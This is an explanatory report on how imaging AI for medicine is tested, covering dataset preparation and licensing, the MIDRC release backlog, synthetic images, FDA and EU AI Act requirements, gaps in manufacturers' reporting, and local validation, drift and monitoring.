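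Each requirement removes some patients. The Scottish team requested 21,418 MRI examinations and obtained usable images from 15,558 (73%). The missing examinations may differ from the rest, since partial scans probably come more often from patients who could not lie still.

Clinical trials offer tidier data because their hospitals follow a protocol and experts have already settled the diagnoses, but these data can still need preparation. *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database* describes this work on MRI scans of 713 women from a completed trial. The team deleted unnecessary files, selected the 62 header fields that AI developers would need, gave the scan types consistent names, and ran repeated automatic checks before a final inspection by hand.

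### Licences and upkeep

Unclear licensing can make a finished dataset unusable. Reinke and colleagues found that 81% of the competition datasets were publicly available, though many required registration or the organisers' approval. Among the 398 tasks whose licensing they could interpret, 80% had some inconsistency. This includes mild cases, such as requiring registration for a dataset with a restrictive licence, which is often sensible for medical images. More seriously, 38% had licensing that might break the rules. For 20% of the tasks, the same data were listed under different licences in different sources, and 16% had no licence, in which case copyright law may forbid reuse.

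Licences restrict companies more than universities. Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use add up to 44% of the licences that Reinke and colleagues list. A manufacturer would need separate permission from the owner to test a product on images under these licences, and the owner may have left the university that collected them.

Datasets also cost money after release. The Scottish scans take up more than 185 terabytes, and Vanderbilt's team says the cost of its research archive and cloud storage is a significant consideration. The team keeps the archive separate so that researchers' downloads don't slow down the system doctors use. Datasets can disappear when nobody pays for upkeep. For 8% of the tasks with interpretable licences, the licence still existed but the data were gone.

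### The queue at MIDRC

MIDRC gives the clearest view of where the process slows down, because its staff publish counts of studies received and released. These figures come from Radiology Business for 2022, MIDRC itself for 2024, and Kinahan, in *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, for 2025:

| Date | Received | Released | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2022 | about 125,000 | 29,630 | about 95,000 |
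| Spring 2024 | 309,270 | 172,889 | 136,381 |
| 11 February 2025 | 567,397 | 189,997 | 377,400 |

Between the last two dates, hospitals sent in about 258,000 studies and MIDRC released about 17,000. Kinahan, a radiology researcher at the University of Washington, lists all 377,400 unreleased studies as pending, but MIDRC may be deliberately withholding some of them for testing. If it withheld a fifth of everything it received, about 264,000 studies would still be waiting for release, up from about 75,000 in spring 2024.

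MIDRC released roughly 6,000 studies a month from 2022 to 2024 and 1,700 a month after that. Clearing the 264,000 studies awaiting release would take almost four years at the faster rate and about 13 at the slower one. Neither figure is a forecast, because a few very large deliveries could explain the jump in 2025, and releases may have caught up since. But hospitals' willingness to send images was not the constraint at that point, because the images had already arrived and were waiting for quality checks and harmonisation. MIDRC's entire intake was still only about 0.1% of the 607 million imaging procedures that Kinahan reports for the US in 2023 alone.

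### What it costs and who pays

Published costs per case are rare, so staff hours are the best available guide. According to *Smartphone imaging repository*, the centres that coordinate multi-hospital studies budget one to two hours of staff time to collect each scan, or 1,000 to 2,000 hours for 1,000 scans. That is three to six times as long as the children's X-ray team spent labelling a similar number. Radiologists are paid far more per hour than coordinators, so the difference in cost is smaller. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites industry estimates of around a million dollars to annotate a large dataset, but doesn't give the dataset's size.

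The smartphone paper proposes filming CT scans from a hospital's screen, which would cut the site's work to about 17 hours per 1,000 patients. The films were good enough for people to measure bleeding in the head. However, most AI products take the original files, so they couldn't be tested on the films. The films also lack the file header that records which scanner was used.

US government funding in 2026 was uncertain. *Hill Day 2026 highlights weight of imaging data in biomedical research* (Carey, 2026) reports that a discussion organised by a radiology research academy in March covered uncertainties in how the NIH funds research. The NIH published a notice in February about sustaining MIDRC's operations and maintenance (GovContractFinder, *A-MIDRC Sustainment of Operations & Maintenance*, 2026), and in May it was looking for contractors to support the repository. Neither notice commits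 any money. The website of Bridge2AI, an NIH programme that builds datasets for AI, has a banner saying it is "under review for potential modification in compliance with Administration directives".

Money for new projects is easier to find than money for maintaining old ones. In July 2026 the NIH launched PRIMED-AI, a programme for AI tools that combine imaging with other health data. The programme also funds a centre to verify and validate the tools, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). The centre will assess tools developed within the programme, so it may not help anyone else.

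### Marketplaces and shared infrastructure

The European Health Data Space, a European Union regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes, including testing AI. Holders can recover the cost of preparing the data. As adopted, these duties begin in March 2029 for most kinds of data, so the regulation has not yet made any test images available.

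The EU has also funded cancer imaging collections. *Data infrastructures for AI in medical imaging* compares five such projects as they stood in 2023. Three of them hold prostate cancer cases, but the projects organised their data differently, and some permanently removed patients' identities while others replaced them with a code. Testers must therefore harmonise the prostate scans from all three before combining them. Another EU project, EUCAIM, began in 2023 to connect these and other collections through one platform.

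The US government is trying to create a market for medical imaging data. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious health technology, says it started the Imaging Data Exchange (INDEX) to connect hospitals that hold images with companies that need them. Kinahan listed INDEX as still in development in early 2025. (AI)2DEX, a marketplace based on the programme, has since released an early (beta) version for testing.

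In November 2026 the agency also backed the Harbor project. Bruce (2026), in *Boston Children’s, U of Utah land up to $42M*, reports that it will let researchers use hospitals' imaging data without the data leaving the hospitals. According to Deans (2026), in *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides*, it should also make data from different institutions usable together and help hospitals analyse their own collections, which gives them a reason to join besides payment. The project is too new to have delivered anything.

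Commercial brokers, which collect de-identified scans from hospitals and sell access to them, have delivered the most images. Segmed offers more than 60 million imaging records, according to AuntMinnie's *Segmed teams with Nvidia and RadImageNet*. The lung scan team got 385 of its studies from Segmed. Imaging Technology News' *Gradient Health, DataFirst Team Up to Expand Access for AI* (2025) reports that Gradient Health, another broker, arranged in 2025 for imaging providers that use a particular company's software to earn money by sharing scans.

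A large catalogue helps a tester building a covering set find rare cases or images from a particular scanner. But a buyer can't tell from the number of records how many have a biopsy result or a second reading, and usually has to arrange those. Private purchases also add little to the public evidence. If two manufacturers buy different images from the same broker, nobody can compare their products' scores, and outsiders can't check the labels as Oakden-Rayner did with the NIH collection.

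### Why generated images don't fill the gaps

Developers can also train a model to generate medical images. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) recommends training AI systems on synthetic or simulated images first and then refining them on real ones, to save on data collection. This is a reasonable way to train because a test on real patients will reveal if the system learned little from poor synthetic images. The test won't reveal this if its images are synthetic too.

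An image generator learns from real images, so its output has the same gaps, and a more accurate generator reproduces them more closely. If most of an archive's patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain, most of the generated images of pneumothorax will show one too, and a model that only detects drains will score as well on the synthetic test as on the archive.

Producing more images doesn't help, although it makes the result look more precise. Suppose a real collection of 200 cancers includes 10 of a rare type, and a generator trained on it produces 10,000 synthetic cancers, 500 of them rare. If a model finds 75% of the rare ones, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for 500 cases. But if the 500 images are variations on the 10 original patients, they contain roughly as much information as those 10 patients, and the margin should be about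 27 points. The generator also can't learn a type of cancer that is missing from the collection.

Labeling is another problem with synthetic images. An image is labeled as cancer because someone prompted the generator to produce cancer, and there is no biopsy to confirm it. If the generator produces a benign lump instead, a model that correctly classifies the image as benign is scored as wrong.

Simulation works better when it uses knowledge from physics rather than from patient images, as when testers alter real CT scans to imitate other scanner settings. But neither kind of simulation can supply patients missing from the original data.

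*Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) describes a new tool for checking synthetic images, developed by researchers at Virginia Tech and three other universities. It combines statistics with computational topology, which describes the shape of the structures in an image, such as its connected regions and holes. The researchers compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. They aim to shorten clinical trials of new scanners from years to months, and are discussing a version of the tool with the FDA.

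The tool can detect a generator that distorts reality, but it compares synthetic images with real ones, so it can't detect what is missing from both. If neither set includes women with dense breasts, the two can still match. To check that synthetic mammograms represent a country's patients, testers would need real mammograms that represent them, and they could use those to test the AI model directly. The method suits narrower questions, such as how a change in dose affects images of well-studied types of patients.

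### Do the data already exist?

Raw images are plentiful, so good validation datasets may instead be scarce because nobody pays or requires hospitals to share their data. The Scottish archive holds 57.3 million radiology studies. A Japanese research platform has collected more than 400 million images since 2017, according to *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image*. Kinahan attributes the rarity of sharing to a lack of motivation and resources, as well as to privacy concerns.

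Researchers who promise to share their data often don't. Reinke and colleagues cite work in clinical epidemiology which found that stating data are "available upon request" has about the same effect as no statement. Paying for data seems to make more of it available. In Kinahan's list of large collections from early 2025, three commercial ones each offered more than a million examinations, compared with about 190,000 released by MIDRC and 93,000 in The Cancer Imaging Archive.

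Another common explanation is a lack of public repositories with data from many institutions. Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj (2025), in *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine*, reviewed 108 papers and report that this is a major barrier, but they cite only two papers for it. Repositories could also be lacking because hospitals have no reason to contribute.

MIDRC and Scotland are better evidence, because both had largely solved the sharing problem. Hospitals sent MIDRC their images, but two thirds were still unreleased in February 2025. Scotland has a public health service, a national archive and a single number for each patient. The dementia team there still had to wait seven months for approval and sort out millions of inconsistent headers, and it kept 73% of the examinations it requested. Galbusera and Cina (2024), in *Image annotation and curation in radiology*, make a similar point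 about individual hospitals, which have many images that developers can't use because they aren't annotated.

The rival explanation is therefore right that money matters and that images are not scarce, at least for common diseases in rich countries. But paying hospitals to hand over images would solve only part of the problem. Somebody also has to pay for cleaning, labelling and upkeep, which benefit every later user but which no single user has much reason to fund. For rare diseases, and in countries with few scanners, the images may be scarce too, and neither paying hospitals nor compelling them to share can produce more quickly.

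Scotland's experience also suggests that much of the work needs doing only once. Other researchers can now apply for the head scans with a shorter form, and must add their own results to the collection so that later teams can reuse the labels. Approval takes 2 to 12 weeks for the UK's OPTIMAM collection of breast images, which already has an access committee and a standard contract, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

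The European Health Data Space will be a good test of whether the main obstacle is hospitals' reluctance or the work of preparing data. If it is reluctance, usable test sets should multiply soon after the duties begin in 2029. If it is preparation, the new access bodies will build up queues like MIDRC's.

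## What do regulators ask for, and what do manufacturers report?

Manufacturers have little reason to pay for a large, varied test set unless regulators or buyers demand one. Neither the US nor the EU sets a minimum number of patients or hospitals for testing imaging AI, and there is little public information about how manufacturers tested their products.

### Comparison with a device already on sale

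Most medical AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use, be as safe and effective, and not raise different safety questions if its technology differs. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between September 1995 and July 2023, 668 took this route. Another 20 went through De Novo review, for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and three through premarket approval, the strictest route.

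A manufacturer can often pass review with retrospective data, meaning images that hospitals took before the study began. A 510(k) reviewer compares the new device with an older one and doesn't ask whether it helps patients live longer. Stored scans with known diagnoses can be used for that comparison, because a program's output doesn't depend on when it is run. If the program is meant to help a doctor decide, the FDA usually expects a reader study, in which doctors read images with and without the program, but those images can also come from an archive. Among the 305 devices whose public summaries gave the timing of data collection, 252 relied on retrospective data alone. Testing on old scans is cheap and quick, but it can't cover cases that are missing from the archive.

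Performance can also decline over a series of comparisons. If reviewers accepted any program whose sensitivity was at most two points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. The FDA doesn't apply such a mechanical rule, but this route doesn't require new clinical evidence for every device. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that contained no AI.

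### What the FDA recommends

In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA describes the test data it would like to see in an application:

| Topic | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Target population | Explain how the data represent the intended patients in disease severity and subtype, demographics and imaging equipment |
| Sites | In general, test at sites that supplied no development data; at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate" |
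| Separation | Keep the test data away from the developers, and describe the controls |
| Subgroups | Report accuracy by features such as sex, age, race, severity, site and equipment, with confidence intervals |
| Cleaning | Process test images only in ways that match what the product will meet in use |
| Reference standard | Describe its uncertainty and, if clinicians set it, their number, qualifications and disagreements |
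| Foreign data | Explain how patients and medical practice compare with those in the US |

A manufacturer that followed all of this would avoid many of the faults described earlier. The weakest item is the number of sites, since results from three hospitals predict performance at a fourth very poorly. The FDA also warns that a misleading feature is hard to detect if it appears in both the development and the test data, and adding new sites doesn't remove a shortcut as widespread as the chest drain.

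The FDA writes that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models are more sensitive to quirks in the data. This could make suitable datasets scarcer. A manufacturer with excellent test images from Stockholm and Nairobi might still need images from US hospitals.

None of this is binding. The FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025 and took comments until 7 April. The American Medical Association was largely positive and urged the agency to finalise it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish only "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and the guidance still appears to be a draft. Two other planned documents, on choosing a predicate and on when a 510(k) application needs clinical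 data, are on a list headed "under construction".

### Generative AI

The FDA has since turned to generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as a written radiology report. MedTech Dive reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by 2026, but none based on generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

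The FDA normally relies on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but in the paper it says that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests assessing competence instead, roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the two stages. The first, benchmarking, would use reusable tests and datasets to check knowledge, analysis and safety. The second, clinical confirmation, could mean running the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside normal care, or conducting a prospective study.

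The FDA's doubt applies more to a chatbot than to a program that drafts reports from chest X-rays. Patients can ask a chatbot anything, but the X-ray program's inputs are still chest X-rays, which testers can sample from the target population. Scoring the reports is harder, because each one makes many statements and may also leave out a finding it should mention. Testers could score each important finding separately, using sensitivity and specificity.

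The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should set the pass mark, which she thinks should come before any discussion of methods.

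More than 500 comments arrived, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as competing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects to the idea of general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. Such tests are closer to ordinary external validation than the FDA's proposal is.

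Formal rules could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will legally require representative test data for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside certification body. Most software that reads scans for diagnosis needs this approval.

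Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. "Validation" here means tuning. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and must take account of the place and setting of use. Manufacturers must also examine the data for biases and gaps.

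The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of patients or sites, and doesn't require the test data to come from a different hospital than the training data. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet its criteria together, but it is unclear whether a broad training set could make up for a narrow test set. If it could, a manufacturer could satisfy the law without measuring accuracy on the patients missing from the test set.

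The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Products on sale by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires a clinical evaluation of each device but has no article on test datasets.

Article 10 may never apply directly to scan-reading software. In a separate revision of the medical device rules, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply automatically. The Commission could then write similar requirements into the device rules.

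### What the public record shows

Three groups of researchers have compared the FDA's list of AI devices with the published evidence:

| Devices | Cleared up to | Where the researchers looked | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691 | July 2023 | The FDA's public decision summaries | 323 summaries (46.7%) gave no study design |
| 903 | August 2024 | Public documents supporting each clearance | 505 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study |
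| 1,357 | December 2025 | A trial register and a database of medical papers | 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial; 3 had a study of patient outcomes |

The three groups overlap. The FDA's list is cumulative, so most of the 691 devices are also in the other two. About three quarters of the devices in the first two groups are for radiology, but the rest include heart monitors and laboratory tests.

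Most summaries for the 691 devices left out details a buyer would need. Only 127 (18.4%) gave the number of sites, with a median of four. PatDemographics were described in 31 (4.5%), and 60 (8.7%) gave results for any subgroup. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of the summaries and specificity in 22.0%. Manufacturers reported a randomised trial for six devices.

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. The researchers call this figure the training sample in one place and the sample size in another, so it may not always refer to the test set. With a test set of 300 patients, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% would be about 5 percentage points if half the patients had the disease and about 11 points if a tenth did.

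*Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes George Siontis's study of 903 devices. Of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 145 (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups. The most common design was retrospective, at 38.2%, although many documents didn't specify a design.

Lunde (2026) searched for trials of the 1,357 devices and found that 12 had posted results. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, meaning nobody assigned patients to care with or without the device. Only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

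### Missing reporting or missing testing?

The FDA publishes a short summary of each 510(k) application, which the manufacturer usually writes, and keeps most of the application confidential. Reviewers may therefore have seen site lists and subgroup results that never became public, and a summary without a study design doesn't prove that there was no study.

Siontis and colleagues found that in almost a quarter of the applications the manufacturer said it had done no clinical performance study, and in almost 20% the documents didn't specify whether there was one. Even if all of the unspecified devices had a study, the share tested would rise only from 56% to about three quarters, so at least some of the gap is due to missing testing, not just missing reporting.

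A device with no clinical study may still have been suitably tested. About a quarter of the 903 products were physical devices with AI software, such as scanners. If the AI only sharpens a scanner's pictures, the manufacturer can check much of its performance by scanning a test object. The case for skipping a clinical study is much weaker for software that diagnoses cancer, and the overall percentages don't show how many of the devices without a clinical study were of that type.

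The number of published papers found depends heavily on the search method. Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices (0.9%), while the team that studied 691 devices found at least one for 272 (39.4%). The figures likely differ because Lunde counted only papers from the registered trials, whereas the other team searched by product and company name and accepted any paper that analysed the device's performance. The lower figure does not show that 99% of devices have no published evidence.

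The shortage of trials is harder to dismiss as a reporting problem. Lunde's search may have missed trials registered under an algorithm's research name, but even if it had missed nine out of every ten, only a quarter of the devices would have trials, and about 2% would have a study of patient outcomes.

The distinction matters less to a hospital than to a regulator, because a hospital can't use figures that only the FDA has seen.

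### Subgroups in published studies

Published papers could fill some of these gaps. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Walston, Takita and colleagues reviewed studies of commercial imaging products, which they searched for using PubMed and a public register of such products. They recorded whether each study described its patients' sex, age and race, and whether it gave results for those groups.

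The studies they collected had an average sensitivity of 84%, and the researchers calculated how much an average like this could hide. Of every 100 ill patients, the program misses 16. Men made up 53% of the patients on average. If all 16 missed patients were men, the program would have found 37 of 53, a sensitivity of 70%. If all 16 were women, it would have found 31 of 47, or 66%. In general, for a subgroup that makes up a share $x$ of the ill patients:

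$$\text{lowest possible sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{overall sensitivity}}{x}$$

For small groups, the formula allows a wide range of sensitivities. The median share of Black patients was 9.8%. At that share, a program with an overall sensitivity of 95% could find as few as 49% of the Black patients with the disease. At an overall sensitivity of 85%, the formula gives a negative result, which means the lowest possible value is zero and the program could miss all of them.

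These are calculated worst cases, and a program is unlikely to make all its mistakes in one group. The calculation also uses each group's share of all patients, when it should use each group's share of ill patients.

Separate results for each group would replace these worst cases with measurements, but only if the groups are large enough. Of the studies with subgroup results that Walston and colleagues list, one has 8 patients and another has 26, while the largest mammography studies have tens of thousands. For a program that detects tuberculosis with about 90% sensitivity, the researchers calculate that testers need about 139 men and 139 women with the disease. They use the standard formula for having an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 85% and 95% sensitivity, though their supplement describes it as a formula for a confidence interval. Their example study had 132 patients with tuberculosis.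 If half were women, it had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the sexes.

### The case against heavier demands

Manufacturers argue that further requirements would keep useful tools from patients. Suppose a program helps radiologists find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened. In a country that screens two million women a year, each year without the program would delay the detection of 2,000 cancers. Recruiting hospitals takes months, and small companies would struggle most with the cost.

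The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the FDA that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access, discourage investment and hand leadership to foreign competitors. It also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because sharp category boundaries would encourage companies to design products around them. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argues that the FDA already has enough power to regulate generative AI. The American College of Radiology disagrees and wants updated pathways, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed has also warned, in a comment about monitoring products after sale, that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm both safety and innovation.

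The estimate of 2,000 cancers assumes that the program works as well at the hospitals that buy it as it did in testing, which is what external validation checks. If it does worse there, part of the benefit disappears, and doctors who trust it may miss cancers they would have found alone. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for low-risk tools and for rare diseases where no manufacturer could collect many cases. It is weak for a common disease, because stored images are plentiful and a test at ten hospitals needs no new patients.

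A manufacturer that has already given the FDA its site list, sample sizes and subgroup results could publish them in its summary at almost no cost and without delaying the product. The FDA's draft guidance includes an example of a 510(k) summary with this information. If manufacturers followed that example, the gaps remaining in their summaries would be a much better measure of how much testing is missing.

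## Can one dataset settle whether a system is safe to use?

No single dataset can settle whether a system is safe to use. A good score on stored images doesn't show how well a product will do at a particular hospital, whether its accuracy will last, or whether patients will benefit. Some researchers want every product to go through one shared, independent test, and others want each hospital to run its own.

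### The case for a shared test

Manufacturers currently choose their own test images. If one reports a sensitivity of 90% and another 84%, a buyer can't tell whether the first product is better or was tested on easier cases. Supporters of benchmark datasets, including Sourlos and colleagues, would test every product on the same independently collected images. Sequestering those images, as MIDRC does, would keep developers from training on them.

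Testing both products on the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. If they were tested on different sets of 200 cancers, the six-point gap would have a margin of error of 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. Suppose instead that they were tested on the same 200 cancers. Both found 162, only the first found another 18, and only the second found another 6. The gap is still six points, but its margin of error is 4.7 points, because only the cancers on which the products differ add to the uncertainty.

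A ranking can still mislead a particular buyer. The program in the Swiss screening study found 90.5% of cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. Suppose a rival found 84% on both. If four fifths of a benchmark's cancers came from Siemens machines and the rest from Philips, the first program would rank higher, with 85.5% to the rival's 84%, but a clinic with only Philips machines would do better with the rival. Separate results for each machine would solve this if the benchmark included the clinic's machine.

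### The case against "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They want more external validation, but even good results from dozens of varied hospitals, though reassuring, would not guarantee that a model works at the next one. They therefore also recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model. They question some journals' rule that a paper on a new model must include an external test, because the rule may encourage researchers to report one favourable result.

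In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own past patients and then run it in "silent mode", in which the software records the model's answers but doesn't influence care. The hospital would fine-tune the model on data from the silent period and repeat the tests for as long as it used the model. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that one model can't work equally well everywhere. For example, they would question how a model for predicting hospital readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

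A broken hip looks much the same in Mumbai as in Durham, but an image also carries traces of the hospital where it was taken, which a model can pick up. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients matched on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

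### Why local tests can't replace shared ones

Many hospitals have too few cases for a precise local test. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would see about 30 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 11 points. Collecting the 139 cancers needed for a five-point margin would take more than four years, and the software or the machines might change in that time. A hospital that fine-tunes the model also needs a second group of patients to test the altered version. If each hospital fine-tunes its own model, a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others.

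Staff and labels are scarce too. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues write in *The Challenge Dataset* (2022) that most hospitals probably can't afford to build a large local dataset, and have to trust the vendor's figures, skip local testing or give up on AI. Hospitals could share the work. In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, an imaging AI company, to share evidence and lessons, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). But its members are large, and Aidoc has a stake in the results.

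Results from local tests are also hard to compare, because each hospital has its own patients and labels. A hospital choosing between ten products would have to test all ten itself. And a local test can miss a shortcut that works at that hospital, such as recognising chest drains instead of the disease they treat.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues that the validation required should depend on where a model will be used and what happens if it is wrong. A model built for one hospital mainly needs local tests, while one meant for many hospitals also needs external ones. Under this rule, commercial imaging products need both.

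### A local test with 410 images

Sanayei and colleagues propose a small test with deliberately difficult cases that any hospital could run locally. They tried it at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario, on a commercial program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

They began by defining the program's use and listing the kinds of case most likely to cause trouble. They then calculated how many images each category needed. If a program's true sensitivity is 95%, 68 abnormal images give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%, and 19 images are enough to show that it is above 70%. A stricter minimum requires more images, so they set the strictest one for ordinary X-rays and looser ones for rare findings. The final set was larger than the minimum:

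| Category | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent X-rays | 250 | Accuracy on ordinary patients |
| Poor-quality images | 40 | Blur, rotation and clothing |
| Critical findings | 40 | Dangerous misses |
| Pneumothorax, half with a chest drain | 40 | Reliance on the drain |
| Unusual findings | 20 | Rare conditions |
| A single finding | 20 | Images with only one clue |

They searched radiologists' reports for the difficult cases, and a radiologist confirmed them. They then calculated the program's accuracy in each category, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes.

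On the 250 recent X-rays, sensitivity was 75.2% and specificity was 82.9%, compared with the developer's figures of 95.9% and 93.4%. Sensitivity was 52.5% for critical findings and 50% for both unusual and single findings. A result of 10 out of 20 is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 27% to 73%, but it rules out anything near 95.9%. Three other models that the researchers had trained on public collections had similar trouble. All four models missed an obvious case of air in the space around the heart, which can indicate a surgical emergency.

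Some of the gap may come from abnormalities the program was not built to find, because it looks for ten conditions and the hospital asked whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. These are still misses for a hospital that wants to sort all its X-rays. The search method also leaves out anything the original radiologists overlooked.

The test set was about 1% of the site's 40,000 X-rays a year. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that other sites could collect cases at roughly the same yearly rate, though they haven't checked this elsewhere. The number of images needed depends on the precision required, not the size of the hospital, so a site with 4,000 X-rays a year would also need about 400, which would take ten years to collect at 1% a year. Any hospital can supply 250 recent X-rays, but even at Trillium, finding the scarcest 4% of the images meant searching three years of records. Sanayei and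 colleagues say the method can't replace larger external tests.

### When scanners and patients change

A model's accuracy can also change after a hospital installs it, which researchers call drift. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland:

| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
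|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The predictions went from 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the growing overprediction.

A new imaging machine can also change an AI system's results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports tests of Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 British women. The system flagged 6.3% of women screened on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one, although its results were broadly consistent across manufacturers.

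Before changing some scan settings, such as switching to thicker slices, a hospital can test how the change might affect its software. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman proposes regularly testing lung nodule software on scans altered to imitate different settings. He tried this on 21 public CT scans with 126 nodules. The model found 57 nodules on the original scans, 52 or 53 when noise was added to imitate lower radiation doses, and 33 when the scans were blurred to imitate 5 mm slices.

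The figures are a poor guide to how any commercial product would perform. Soliman treats the scans as external data, but the model's training set came from the same public collection, so the model may have been trained on some of these scans. A sensitivity of only 45% on data from the same collection suggests a fault in the setup. The comparison between settings is still useful.

### Monitoring without the true answers

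To monitor a system's accuracy directly, a hospital needs to know which patients were ill. Biopsy results for flagged patients arrive within weeks, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and some patients never return. Hospitals therefore track figures they have immediately, such as the share of patients the system flags.

Google's researchers tested their system in a silent run at 12 screening sites in London in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds set using images from about 2016. In the first two weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the stored images, so the system still ranked women well but the thresholds were too low. After the researchers raised them, the system flagged 6.7% and 10%. The researchers wanted its rate to be within two percentage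 points of the first reader's, which was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service was still well outside the target.

The share of women flagged is quick to measure but is a poor guide to missed cancers. In the silent run, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening. If the system's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 90% to 60%, the share flagged would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. Two weeks of data gave a margin of error of more than one point at each service, too wide to detect that drop. The whole run included 73 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 7 points. Subgroup results take much longer because the researchers estimate that they need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, which would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations at the run's cancer rate.

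Monitoring gets harder once doctors see the program's answers, because they will then investigate the patients it flags more often than the ones it clears, which creates verification bias. A hospital can reduce this bias by having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared images and by linking its records to a cancer registry. It can also rerun a fixed set of old cases after each software update, which would detect a change in the software but not the effects of a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

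### What stored images can't measure

A test on stored images measures how the software performs by itself. In most clinics a doctor sees the output and may ignore a correct flag or accept a wrong one. Sanayei and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists using an error-prone detection program on mammograms missed more suspicious findings than those working without one. Youssef and colleagues add that doctors at different hospitals may respond differently to the same recommendation.

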